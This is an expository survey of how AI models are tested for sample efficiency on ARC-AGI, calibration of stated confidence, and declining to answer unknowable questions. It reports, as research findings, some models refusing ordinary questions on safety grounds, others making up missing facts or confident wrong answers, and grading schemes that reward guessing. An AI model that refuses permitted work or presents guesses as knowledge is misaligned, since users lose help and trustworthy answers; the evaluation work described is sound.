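Vakde got almost the same scores as TRM without the revision loop, in an hour and a half on one graphics card, for 67 cents. Training on each puzzle separately cut the ARC-AGI-1 score from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so more than half of the score depended on learning from other puzzles. The designer had also given the model prior knowledge of the grid's layout. Without it, the model processed the cells as one long line, and the score fell to 24%.

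It isn't always obvious which part of a design is responsible for its performance. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, TRM's predecessor, has two linked modules that work at different speeds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed a score of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 but found that the two-module design made little difference compared with an ordinary network of similar size. Repeated refinement of the answer during training mattered much more.

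Vakde objects that the figure of 7 million weights for TRM leaves out more than 100 million others, which store information about individual puzzles. TRM also trained extensively on its small dataset. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports about 750,000 training steps with 768 examples each, or about 576 million presentations, mostly of recoloured, rotated or flipped puzzles. A contest entry has time for about a hundredth of that.

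These results show that a system can solve many of the puzzles without billions of weights or any knowledge of language, but they don't show that size is irrelevant. The model card for *arc tiny transformer models* lists a network with 50 million weights that solved 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after processing 3 billion tokens. A network with 440 million weights reached a similar score, 9.25%, with about a quarter as many tokens (0.8 billion). Test-time training, combined with 128 altered versions of each puzzle, raised the smaller network's score to 47.75%, a far bigger gain than the extra size had brought.

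Before 2026, networks trained from scratch scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights has scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24.03%, but on the private puzzles. Frieder's entry, built on a pretrained model with more than 2,000 times as many weights, scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

Whether the 35.69% shows sample efficiency depends on what the network trained on, which Faisal doesn't report. A network trained "from scratch" doesn't use a pretrained language model, but it could still have trained on a million synthetic puzzles, which the contest's rules allow. For this reason, Vakde wants ARC Prize to ban synthetic training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The ban would turn two nearly saturated tests of puzzle-solving into tests of learning from little data.

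## Comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy

The tests of generalisation and sample efficiency score only a system's answers. To measure self-knowledge, a tester also needs the probability the system assigns to each answer being right. If the system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right.

### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose system E answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, or 70%. It gives the other 40 at 50% confidence and gets 20 right, exactly as it should. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

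> calibration error = 60/100 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 40/100 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.12

Real systems use many levels of confidence, so testers sort the answers into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Some testers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) gives the formula for this root-mean-square (RMS) error for its test of computer science proofs. System E's RMS error is 0.15.

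The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence over all answers. Lower is better, and a system that always states 50% scores 0.25. System E also scores 0.25, mostly because of the 18 wrong answers it gave at 90% confidence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a system does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

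A system can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. System F also gets 62 of the 100 questions right, but it states 62% confidence every time, so its calibration error is zero and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) reveals this problem because it measures the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System F scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, while a perfect score is 1.

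| System (each gets 62 right) | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: 90% on 60 answers, 50% on 40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| F: 62% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| G: 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1 |

System G scores very badly on the first two measures, but the pattern in its stated confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Relabelling its confidence would fix those scores, but no relabelling would help with system F.

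None of these scores measures how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model would have zero calibration error if it got everything wrong and stated 0% confidence each time.

### The founding experiments

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of language model at Anthropic, from 800 million to 52 billion weights. Most of the experiments used models that had been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants.

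"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) first used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that a model gave to each answer's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. But both accuracy and calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. The models could compare the options with one another, but were much worse at judging that none of them was right.

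**P(True)** is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. The model first answers a question freely. Researchers then show it the answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of "(A)". They did this for trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, Python programs, and passages with the last word missing.

P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20 in the prompt. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs.

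Larger models were better at judging whether answers were correct on almost every task. Answers that a model gave more than a 50% chance of being correct were more accurate than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking improves faster than answering as models grow. But models of every size judged a small model's answers more accurately than a large one's, probably because a large model's mistakes are more plausible.

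**The probability that the model knows**, or P(IK) for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers, that it can answer a question correctly. To train the model to estimate this, the researchers had it answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then gave the model an extra output for the probability and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the labels. They had also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

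On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated in the larger models. Unfamiliar tasks were harder. These are the results for the largest model, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks in the table:

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
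| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the model trained on trivia had a milder version of system G's problem. It separated the sums it could do from those it couldn't even better than it did for trivia questions, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On the missing-word task, both its separation and its calibration were poor. It gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%.

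Larger models did better on unfamiliar tasks, and so did models trained on more varied ones. But on the school maths problems, which were never in the training data, the wider training mostly turned underconfidence into overconfidence. (The low Brier scores there are flattering, because the model got most of the problems wrong and could score well by predicting failure.)

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had used only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%. Hints towards solving a maths problem also raised P(IK), and irrelevant hints lowered it, but misleading hints partly fooled the model.

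All of these results could still come from the models recognising which questions are hard. To check, the researchers compared two models of the same size and design but with different pretraining data, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's averaged 41% and 48%, respectively. Each model was more confident, on average, on the questions it got right. Question difficulty alone can't explain this, so P(IK) reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but the gaps were small, at five and seven points.

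### Ways of reading a model's confidence

Kadavath and colleagues could retrain their models and see every probability the models assigned. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually see only the text it produces, which rules out methods that need retraining or those probabilities.

| Method | Does it work on closed models? |
|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | Only if the company reveals it |
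| P(True), read as a probability | Only if the company reveals it |
| P(IK), from a trained extra output | No |
| Percentage that the model states | Yes |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Yes |
| Semantic entropy, from counts of answers | Yes |

**Token probabilities** require little extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. But they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model asked to name the first US president may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", though both name the same person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, averaged the token probabilities in answers from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Accuracy generally rose with the average, but the calibration error was 0.318 and many wrong answers had an average above 0.8.

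Getting a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires only a prompt. In a comparison of early commercial models, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that Claude 2's stated confidence was consistently better calibrated than the probabilities of its answers. Claude 1 was worse at stating its confidence than the GPT models. The percentage can also change with the wording of the prompt. Because the model generates it as text, it could reflect how people write, such as sounding sure about capital cities and unsure about medieval poets. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a self-report as introspective only if it depends on the internal state it describes, which a calibration score doesn't test.

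A tester can estimate a model's confidence from **agreement**, the share of its answers that match when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If a model gives the same date in 90 of 100 attempts, the tester treats its confidence as 90%. Simple text matching can underestimate confidence because it counts two wordings of the same answer as different.

**Semantic entropy** deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the model spreads over the groups:

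> semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group

Suppose a model answers "Washington" five times, "George Washington" four times and "John Adams" once. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.36 bits. If the two Washington wordings count as one answer, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.47 bits, which better reflects the model's confidence. If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero.

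Both methods need many answers per question, and neither detects a mistake that the model makes every time. Variety also isn't always a sign of doubt. Kadavath and colleagues measured the entropy of 200 answers per question, without grouping them by meaning, and found that it predicted success on programming problems less well as models grew. The larger models could write the same program correctly in several ways. Grouping by meaning should help in principle, but the tester would have to recognise when two different programs do the same job.

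### SimpleQA: short factual questions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). This OpenAI benchmark has 4,326 questions with short, undisputed answers, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. To measure calibration, Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a percentage confidence that it was correct.

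In tests of four OpenAI models, accuracy rose with stated confidence but was consistently lower than it. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) also found that larger models were better calibrated when it compared four Qwen models, and every model it tested was overconfident when its stated confidence was above 50%.

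Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times. For o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched that answer's accuracy, so this frequency was a better guide to the model's reliability than the percentages it stated.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level or about highly specialised topics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked each model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and reported the RMS calibration error, which was above 70% for every model at launch.

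The table compares launch results with later ones from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard of the company that co-created the test. The table's last column adds each model's accuracy and error to give the confidence that would produce the same error if the model stated it for every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (launch) | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
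| Gemini 1.5 Pro (launch) | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| o1 (launch) | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

Much of the large fall in calibration error comes from more accurate answers. Gemini's error dropped from 88% to 51%, but a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy could get the same 51% by stating 97% confidence every time. The most accurate entry on the leaderboard, at 54.8%, has an error of 39%, which it would also get by always stating 94% confidence. The next entry, with an accuracy of 46.5%, is more impressive because its error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard, required stating much lower confidence.

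However, a less confident model doesn't necessarily judge its own answers better. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated o3's surprisingly low calibration error in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. This cut o1's error from 83% to 45% but barely changed o3's, which went from 34% to 36%. o3's stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale and was not strongly related to whether its answers were right. It had the low error of a less confident model but showed little sign of the ability that AUROC measures.

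On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, o3 was underconfident. It got 96.7% right, but its average stated confidence was 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, the error fell to 9%, even though o3 didn't give the explanation. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect calibration error as much as the choice of model.

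Some of the apparent overconfidence on HLE came from mistakes in the benchmark itself. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, which lowered Gemini 3 Pro's error from 56% to 49% on the full set. On the corrected questions alone, it fell from 74% to 45%.

The way questions are selected also affects how well calibrated a model appears. The HLE team rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and SimpleQA's writers kept a question only if at least one of four attempts by OpenAI models was wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if a designer keeps only the 20 it missed, it will show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. This effect is largest for the models used to filter the questions and smaller for later models. HLE is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident a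 model is in ordinary use, though it is a good source of difficult questions.

Tests without this kind of filter still find overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models by Brier score. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random answers.

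*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to state their confidence, from 0 to 100, in their answers to research questions. When the evidence was hard to find, they stated confidence above 80 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers and below 50 for only 15. The models also routinely stated 90 to 100 and were right far less often than that, which shows poor calibration. The confidence stated for wrong answers wouldn't prove this by itself, since a model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time also makes all its mistakes at 90%.

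### What training for reasoning does to calibration

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *RL-ARC* (2026) describes. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound solution, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that this training improves reasoning but makes models overconfident in wrong answers. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that calibration worsened under GRPO, a common training method of this type. The paper's alternative to GRPO prevented this in models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and was at least as accurate.

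An obvious remedy is to put confidence into the reward. Zhang and colleagues' version subtracts half of the Brier penalty for each answer:

> reward = +1 if right or −1 if wrong, minus 0.5 × (confidence − outcome)²

The model's reward depends on whether its answer is right and how confident it is. A wrong answer gets −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.02 at 20%, while a right answer at 90% gets almost the full 1. Confidence is the average token probability, so the model doesn't have to state a number. This scoring, combined with a reward for declining to answer when the model's other attempts mostly fail, cut the average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

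Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward is the wrong approach, because the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method separates the two goals, and they report that it had the best calibration of the methods they compared and about the same accuracy as GRPO. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a combined reward can still help, but not that it is the best option.

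Models that state their confidence in words tend to use only a narrow range of high numbers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so a model that never produces 30% can't learn that 30% would have scored better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tunes the model to use a wider range before reinforcement learning, with targets based on how often its own attempts succeed. This improved calibration and how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks.

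Experiments that measure a model before and after training suggest that rewarding only right answers harms calibration, at least in the small models that researchers can afford to train, and that developers can repair much of the harm. Comparisons between commercial models seem to contradict the finding of harm. o1-preview was the best calibrated of the models on SimpleQA, and Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence than others. But these comparisons are weaker evidence about the training itself, because the products differ in many ways and their makers may have trained them on calibration as well.

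A well-calibrated model may still answer questions it should decline. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on questions about things they were unlikely to know, such as invented people and recent events. Models with better calibration did not reliably decline more often, although the relationship remains uncertain with so few models.

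## Testing whether a model declines to answer when it does not know

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. To measure it, testers ask questions that a model shouldn't answer and count how often it declines. What the count shows depends on what is wrong with the questions, which come in three kinds:

- **Nobody can answer it.** No one knows which city will be the world's largest in 2300.
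- **The question is faulty.** It has a false premise or leaves out something essential. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight.
- **Others could answer it, but this model can't.** The heat content of a ton of coal coke is in reference tables, but a given model may not have learned it.

Only the third kind directly tests for a gap in the model's own knowledge. Any careful reader can see that the dog's weight is missing, and a model can learn to answer "nobody knows" to questions about the distant future. The wording of the coke question doesn't show whether a particular model knows the figure, so the model has to judge that for itself.

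Testers also have to count refusals on policy grounds separately. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models choose between answering, saying they didn't know, and refusing for safety reasons. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose the safety refusal for 67% of the questions, although they were ordinary ones on subjects such as science and trivia. A tester who counted every non-answer as an admission of ignorance would have mistaken these refusals for caution.

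### Questions with no answer or a missing fact

An early test called SelfAware covers the first kind. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), Zhangyue Yin and colleagues collected 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three reviewers all judged unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions, chosen to match the unanswerable ones as closely as possible in meaning, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart by topic. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) reports that Yin and colleagues found a clear gap between models and people.

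*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have unknown answers, false premises or missing context. Others are unclear, are matters of opinion, or depend on facts that may have changed since the model's training. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers deleted the information that came before the final question. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

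The results ranged from almost perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights.

The most surprising finding concerned training for reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that their developers had started from, so each pair shared a design and pretraining data. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, even in maths and science. They often invented the missing information. Giving them more room to reason raised accuracy, but abstention stayed flat or got worse. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)

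The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but do not report this in their answers. These results suggest that the training has more effect on how a model responds when it is uncertain than on whether it is uncertain.

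The training reward seems to matter more than reasoning itself in whether a model abstains. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on questions of which about 30% had no answer. On those, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. It became competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at handling unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

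But this reward trains a model to spot faulty questions, not to decline when it lacks the answer. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scored 0 and "I don't know" scored −1, so a model that recognised the question as answerable but couldn't answer it would score higher by guessing.

It isn't clear whether reasoning training still harms abstention in the leading models of 2026. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer evidence is indirect. Jung and Gonen (2026) found in *PHANTOMBENCH* that reasoning models made up more answers than ordinary ones, but they compared different model families, mostly from 2025. One reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, did better at medium reasoning effort than at low. Şenol and colleagues compared four newer models with their predecessors, including GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-4o mini, and the newer model scored higher each time. However,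 they tested with reasoning switched off, so their results can't answer the question.

### Things that do not exist

PhantomBench uses questions about 62,411 invented terms and names. The questions falsely imply that these are real, and nothing in the wording reveals otherwise. To notice the false premise, a model has to recognise that it knows nothing about the term or name, which makes the test close to the third kind.

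Jung and Gonen made the concepts by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", for example, and a list of accidents produced the "Delta Air train crash". They then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded any concept that appeared in them. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the concepts they checked might exist, but removing those didn't change the findings.

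Some prompts ask whether the thing exists, while others assume it does. The table shows how often models failed to abstain on a set of invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
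| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash usually recognised that a made-up term didn't exist when asked directly, yet it explained the meaning of about four in ten such terms. It also did worse than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of eight comparisons, so newer models were not always better. Of 64 sampled abstentions, 11 contained false information about something related.

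Testing a model on invented concepts is mainly useful if it predicts how the model behaves on real concepts it barely knows. The researchers compared abstention on invented concepts with abstention on rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the documents, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with abstention on rare concepts and 0.306 with abstention on common ones.

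This is good evidence that a model's tendency to decline carries over to rare concepts, at least among the eight models compared, seven of which were small open models. It doesn't show that a model declines the right questions. A model should answer a question about a rare disease it knows, and the correlation doesn't account for which diseases each model knows.

Şenol and colleagues tested four kinds of ignorance, with 750 questions on each: invented entities, events after the model's training, obscure facts, and values blacked out of a document in the prompt. Models that did well on one of the first three generally did well on the other two (correlations of 0.82 to 0.95), but scores on the blacked-out documents showed no clear relationship with the rest. Claude 4 Sonnet came first of 14 models on invented entities but eleventh on documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented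 entities and first on documents. With so few models, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but a tester shouldn't assume that a model that does well when a document lacks the answer will also do well when it never learned the answer.

When the value was missing from the document, the models declined to answer 96.6% of the time. As a control, the researchers put the value back, and the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time, so they weren't refusing everything.

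### Useful and needless abstention

A model can score perfectly on unanswerable questions by never answering anything. Know2Guess therefore mixes 960 answerable questions, taken from five public collections, with 240 invented ones that have no supported answer. One of the invented questions is who made a mural called "Northern Survey" for the civic hall of Alderport, a town that doesn't exist. The overall score is the share of questions for which the model either answers an answerable question correctly or says it doesn't know the answer to an invented one.

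Meng and colleagues tested nine open models on 1,080 of the questions. The table below shows the results for four of them. The last row shows the calculated results for a program that always says "I don't know".

| Model | Correct on answerable | Needless abstention | Useful abstention | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 5.7% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.2% | 3.6% | 93.9% | 54.0% |
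| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 36.0% | 100% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 35.5% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 100% | 19.7% |

Qwen3-8B would have come first in a test with only unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones.

The useful abstentions may not reflect self-knowledge, for two reasons. First, a simple classifier that looked only at words and letter sequences could tell the invented questions from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98, partly because words such as "observatory" and "festival" were more common in the invented ones. A model might use the same cues. Second, abstention depends heavily on the prompt. Shortening the instructions presumably did not change what Llama 3 8B knew, but it raised the model's useful abstention from 11% to 73% and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by only four points.

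The label "needless" is also questionable because it covers every abstention on a question with a known answer, including those where the model would have been wrong. Qwen3-8B got only 54% right when it answered, so many of its abstentions labelled needless were probably sensible.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by asking the model for its best guess after every abstention. If the guess is wrong, the model was right to abstain. The questions came from PopQA, a set of answerable factual questions about mostly obscure subjects, so this directly tests the third kind. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. Llama 3 8B, given the same instruction, answered almost none of the questions.

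### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that an instruction to abstain "if uncertain" doesn't specify how confident a model must be to answer, and that ordinary benchmarks set this threshold at zero, usually without stating it.

The first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. DeepSeek-V3, told to answer only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On a typical benchmark, a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores slightly higher on average than answering "I don't know". The same holds for any question where a guess has some chance of being right. If two models know the same facts, the one that always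 guesses will therefore score higher on average than the one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for an answer containing made-up facts.

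According to "Why Language Models Hallucinate", pretraining produces some errors before grading has any effect, because a model can't infer an arbitrary fact such as a birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper argues that grading then discourages developers from training the model to stop guessing.

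Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to enforce this with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, then:

> expected score for answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, and cancelling the ct terms leaves c > t. So the model scores higher on average by answering exactly when its chance of being right, c, exceeds the threshold, t.

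The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The September 2025 version of the paper gives 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) At the 75% threshold, a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

The rule also penalises poor calibration. System E in the previous section gave 60 answers at 90% confidence and got 42 right. With a threshold of 75%, it would answer those 60 questions and score 42 − 18 × 3 = −12, which is lower than the 0 it would get for leaving the whole test blank.

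### Objections to penalising errors

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that rewarding models for admitting ignorance during training can make them abstain indiscriminately. They add that few benchmarks reward abstention, so a model trained on those few may overfit and generalise poorly. Llama's near-total abstention on PopQA shows that excessive caution is a real danger. But the penalty rule gives no points for abstaining, so a model that abstains when its confidence is above the threshold scores lower on average than it would by answering. Kalai and colleagues also want to add the rule to the main benchmarks, which would address the shortage of suitable benchmarks.

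The choice of threshold looks arbitrary, since a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a quiz. The researchers concede this, but reply that the exact number matters less if the prompt states it, because a model can then adjust to it and the same model could be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, the penalty for wrong answers determines whether a model that often declines to answer scores better than one that rarely does.

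Some evidence suggests that models respond to stated payoffs. Zong and colleagues offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. They also asked for a stated confidence and added principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini then declined to answer 64% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, a better balance than under the plain instruction. However, keeping the same number of answers but choosing those with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better.

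Web search may not eliminate the problem. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots recognise invented terms, because searching for them returns nothing. But searching for a rare real term may return a few results without giving the model enough information to answer reliably, and a test that marks answers only as right or wrong would still reward a guess.

The argument is weakest in the step from grading to the behaviour of actual models. The proof shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but not that developers train models to maximise benchmark scores. The paper also reports no experiment in which a change of grading led to a more honest model. Reinforcement learning experiments with right-or-wrong rewards left small models overconfident, which makes the step plausible. Changing the leaderboards would influence training only if developers cared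 about the new scores.

### AA-Omniscience: an index with a penalty

The company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of this kind in a public ranking. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer that an expert might know. The coke question comes from this test. Models answer without search or other tools, so this is also a test of the third kind.

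The score runs from −100 to 100:

> Omniscience Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai's rule.

The index can reverse a ranking by accuracy, as in these results from the November 2025 launch. The shares of wrong answers, and every index except Claude 4.1 Opus's, are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures in the paper.

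| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy of all 36 models but scored below Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered less than half as many questions correctly. Of the questions each model did not get right, Haiku abstained on most, while GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81%. All four models now have successors, so the table illustrates how the index works but doesn't show which models currently lead.

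Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation but say it is rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. One could also consider that ranking fair under the chosen penalty, because a model with a negative score gave more wrong answers than right ones. But as with Humanity's Last Exam, the designers selected questions that are hard for leading models, so the scores are a poor predictor of performance in ordinary use.

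A more serious problem is that the instructions, as the paper describes them, don't state the threshold. They tell the model that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. A model that is 60% sure would gain on average by answering, but it could reasonably interpret the instructions as telling it to abstain. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how they interpret "confident". Kalai and colleagues wanted to remove this ambiguity by stating the threshold in the prompt.

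## Testing whether a model can predict its own success

A language model can answer a factual question in seconds, so letting it try first and report its confidence afterwards takes little time. But a programming job can take many minutes and leave broken code behind, so whoever assigns it would like to know the chance of success before the model starts, or at least before it finishes.

A model has less information when it forecasts its success than when it judges its confidence in a finished answer, because it has no answer to check yet. Kadavath and colleagues' "do I know this" probability was also a forecast, but for questions with short answers. On a longer task, the model has to predict whether a series of steps will work, including steps it hasn't planned.

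### Forecasts before the work starts

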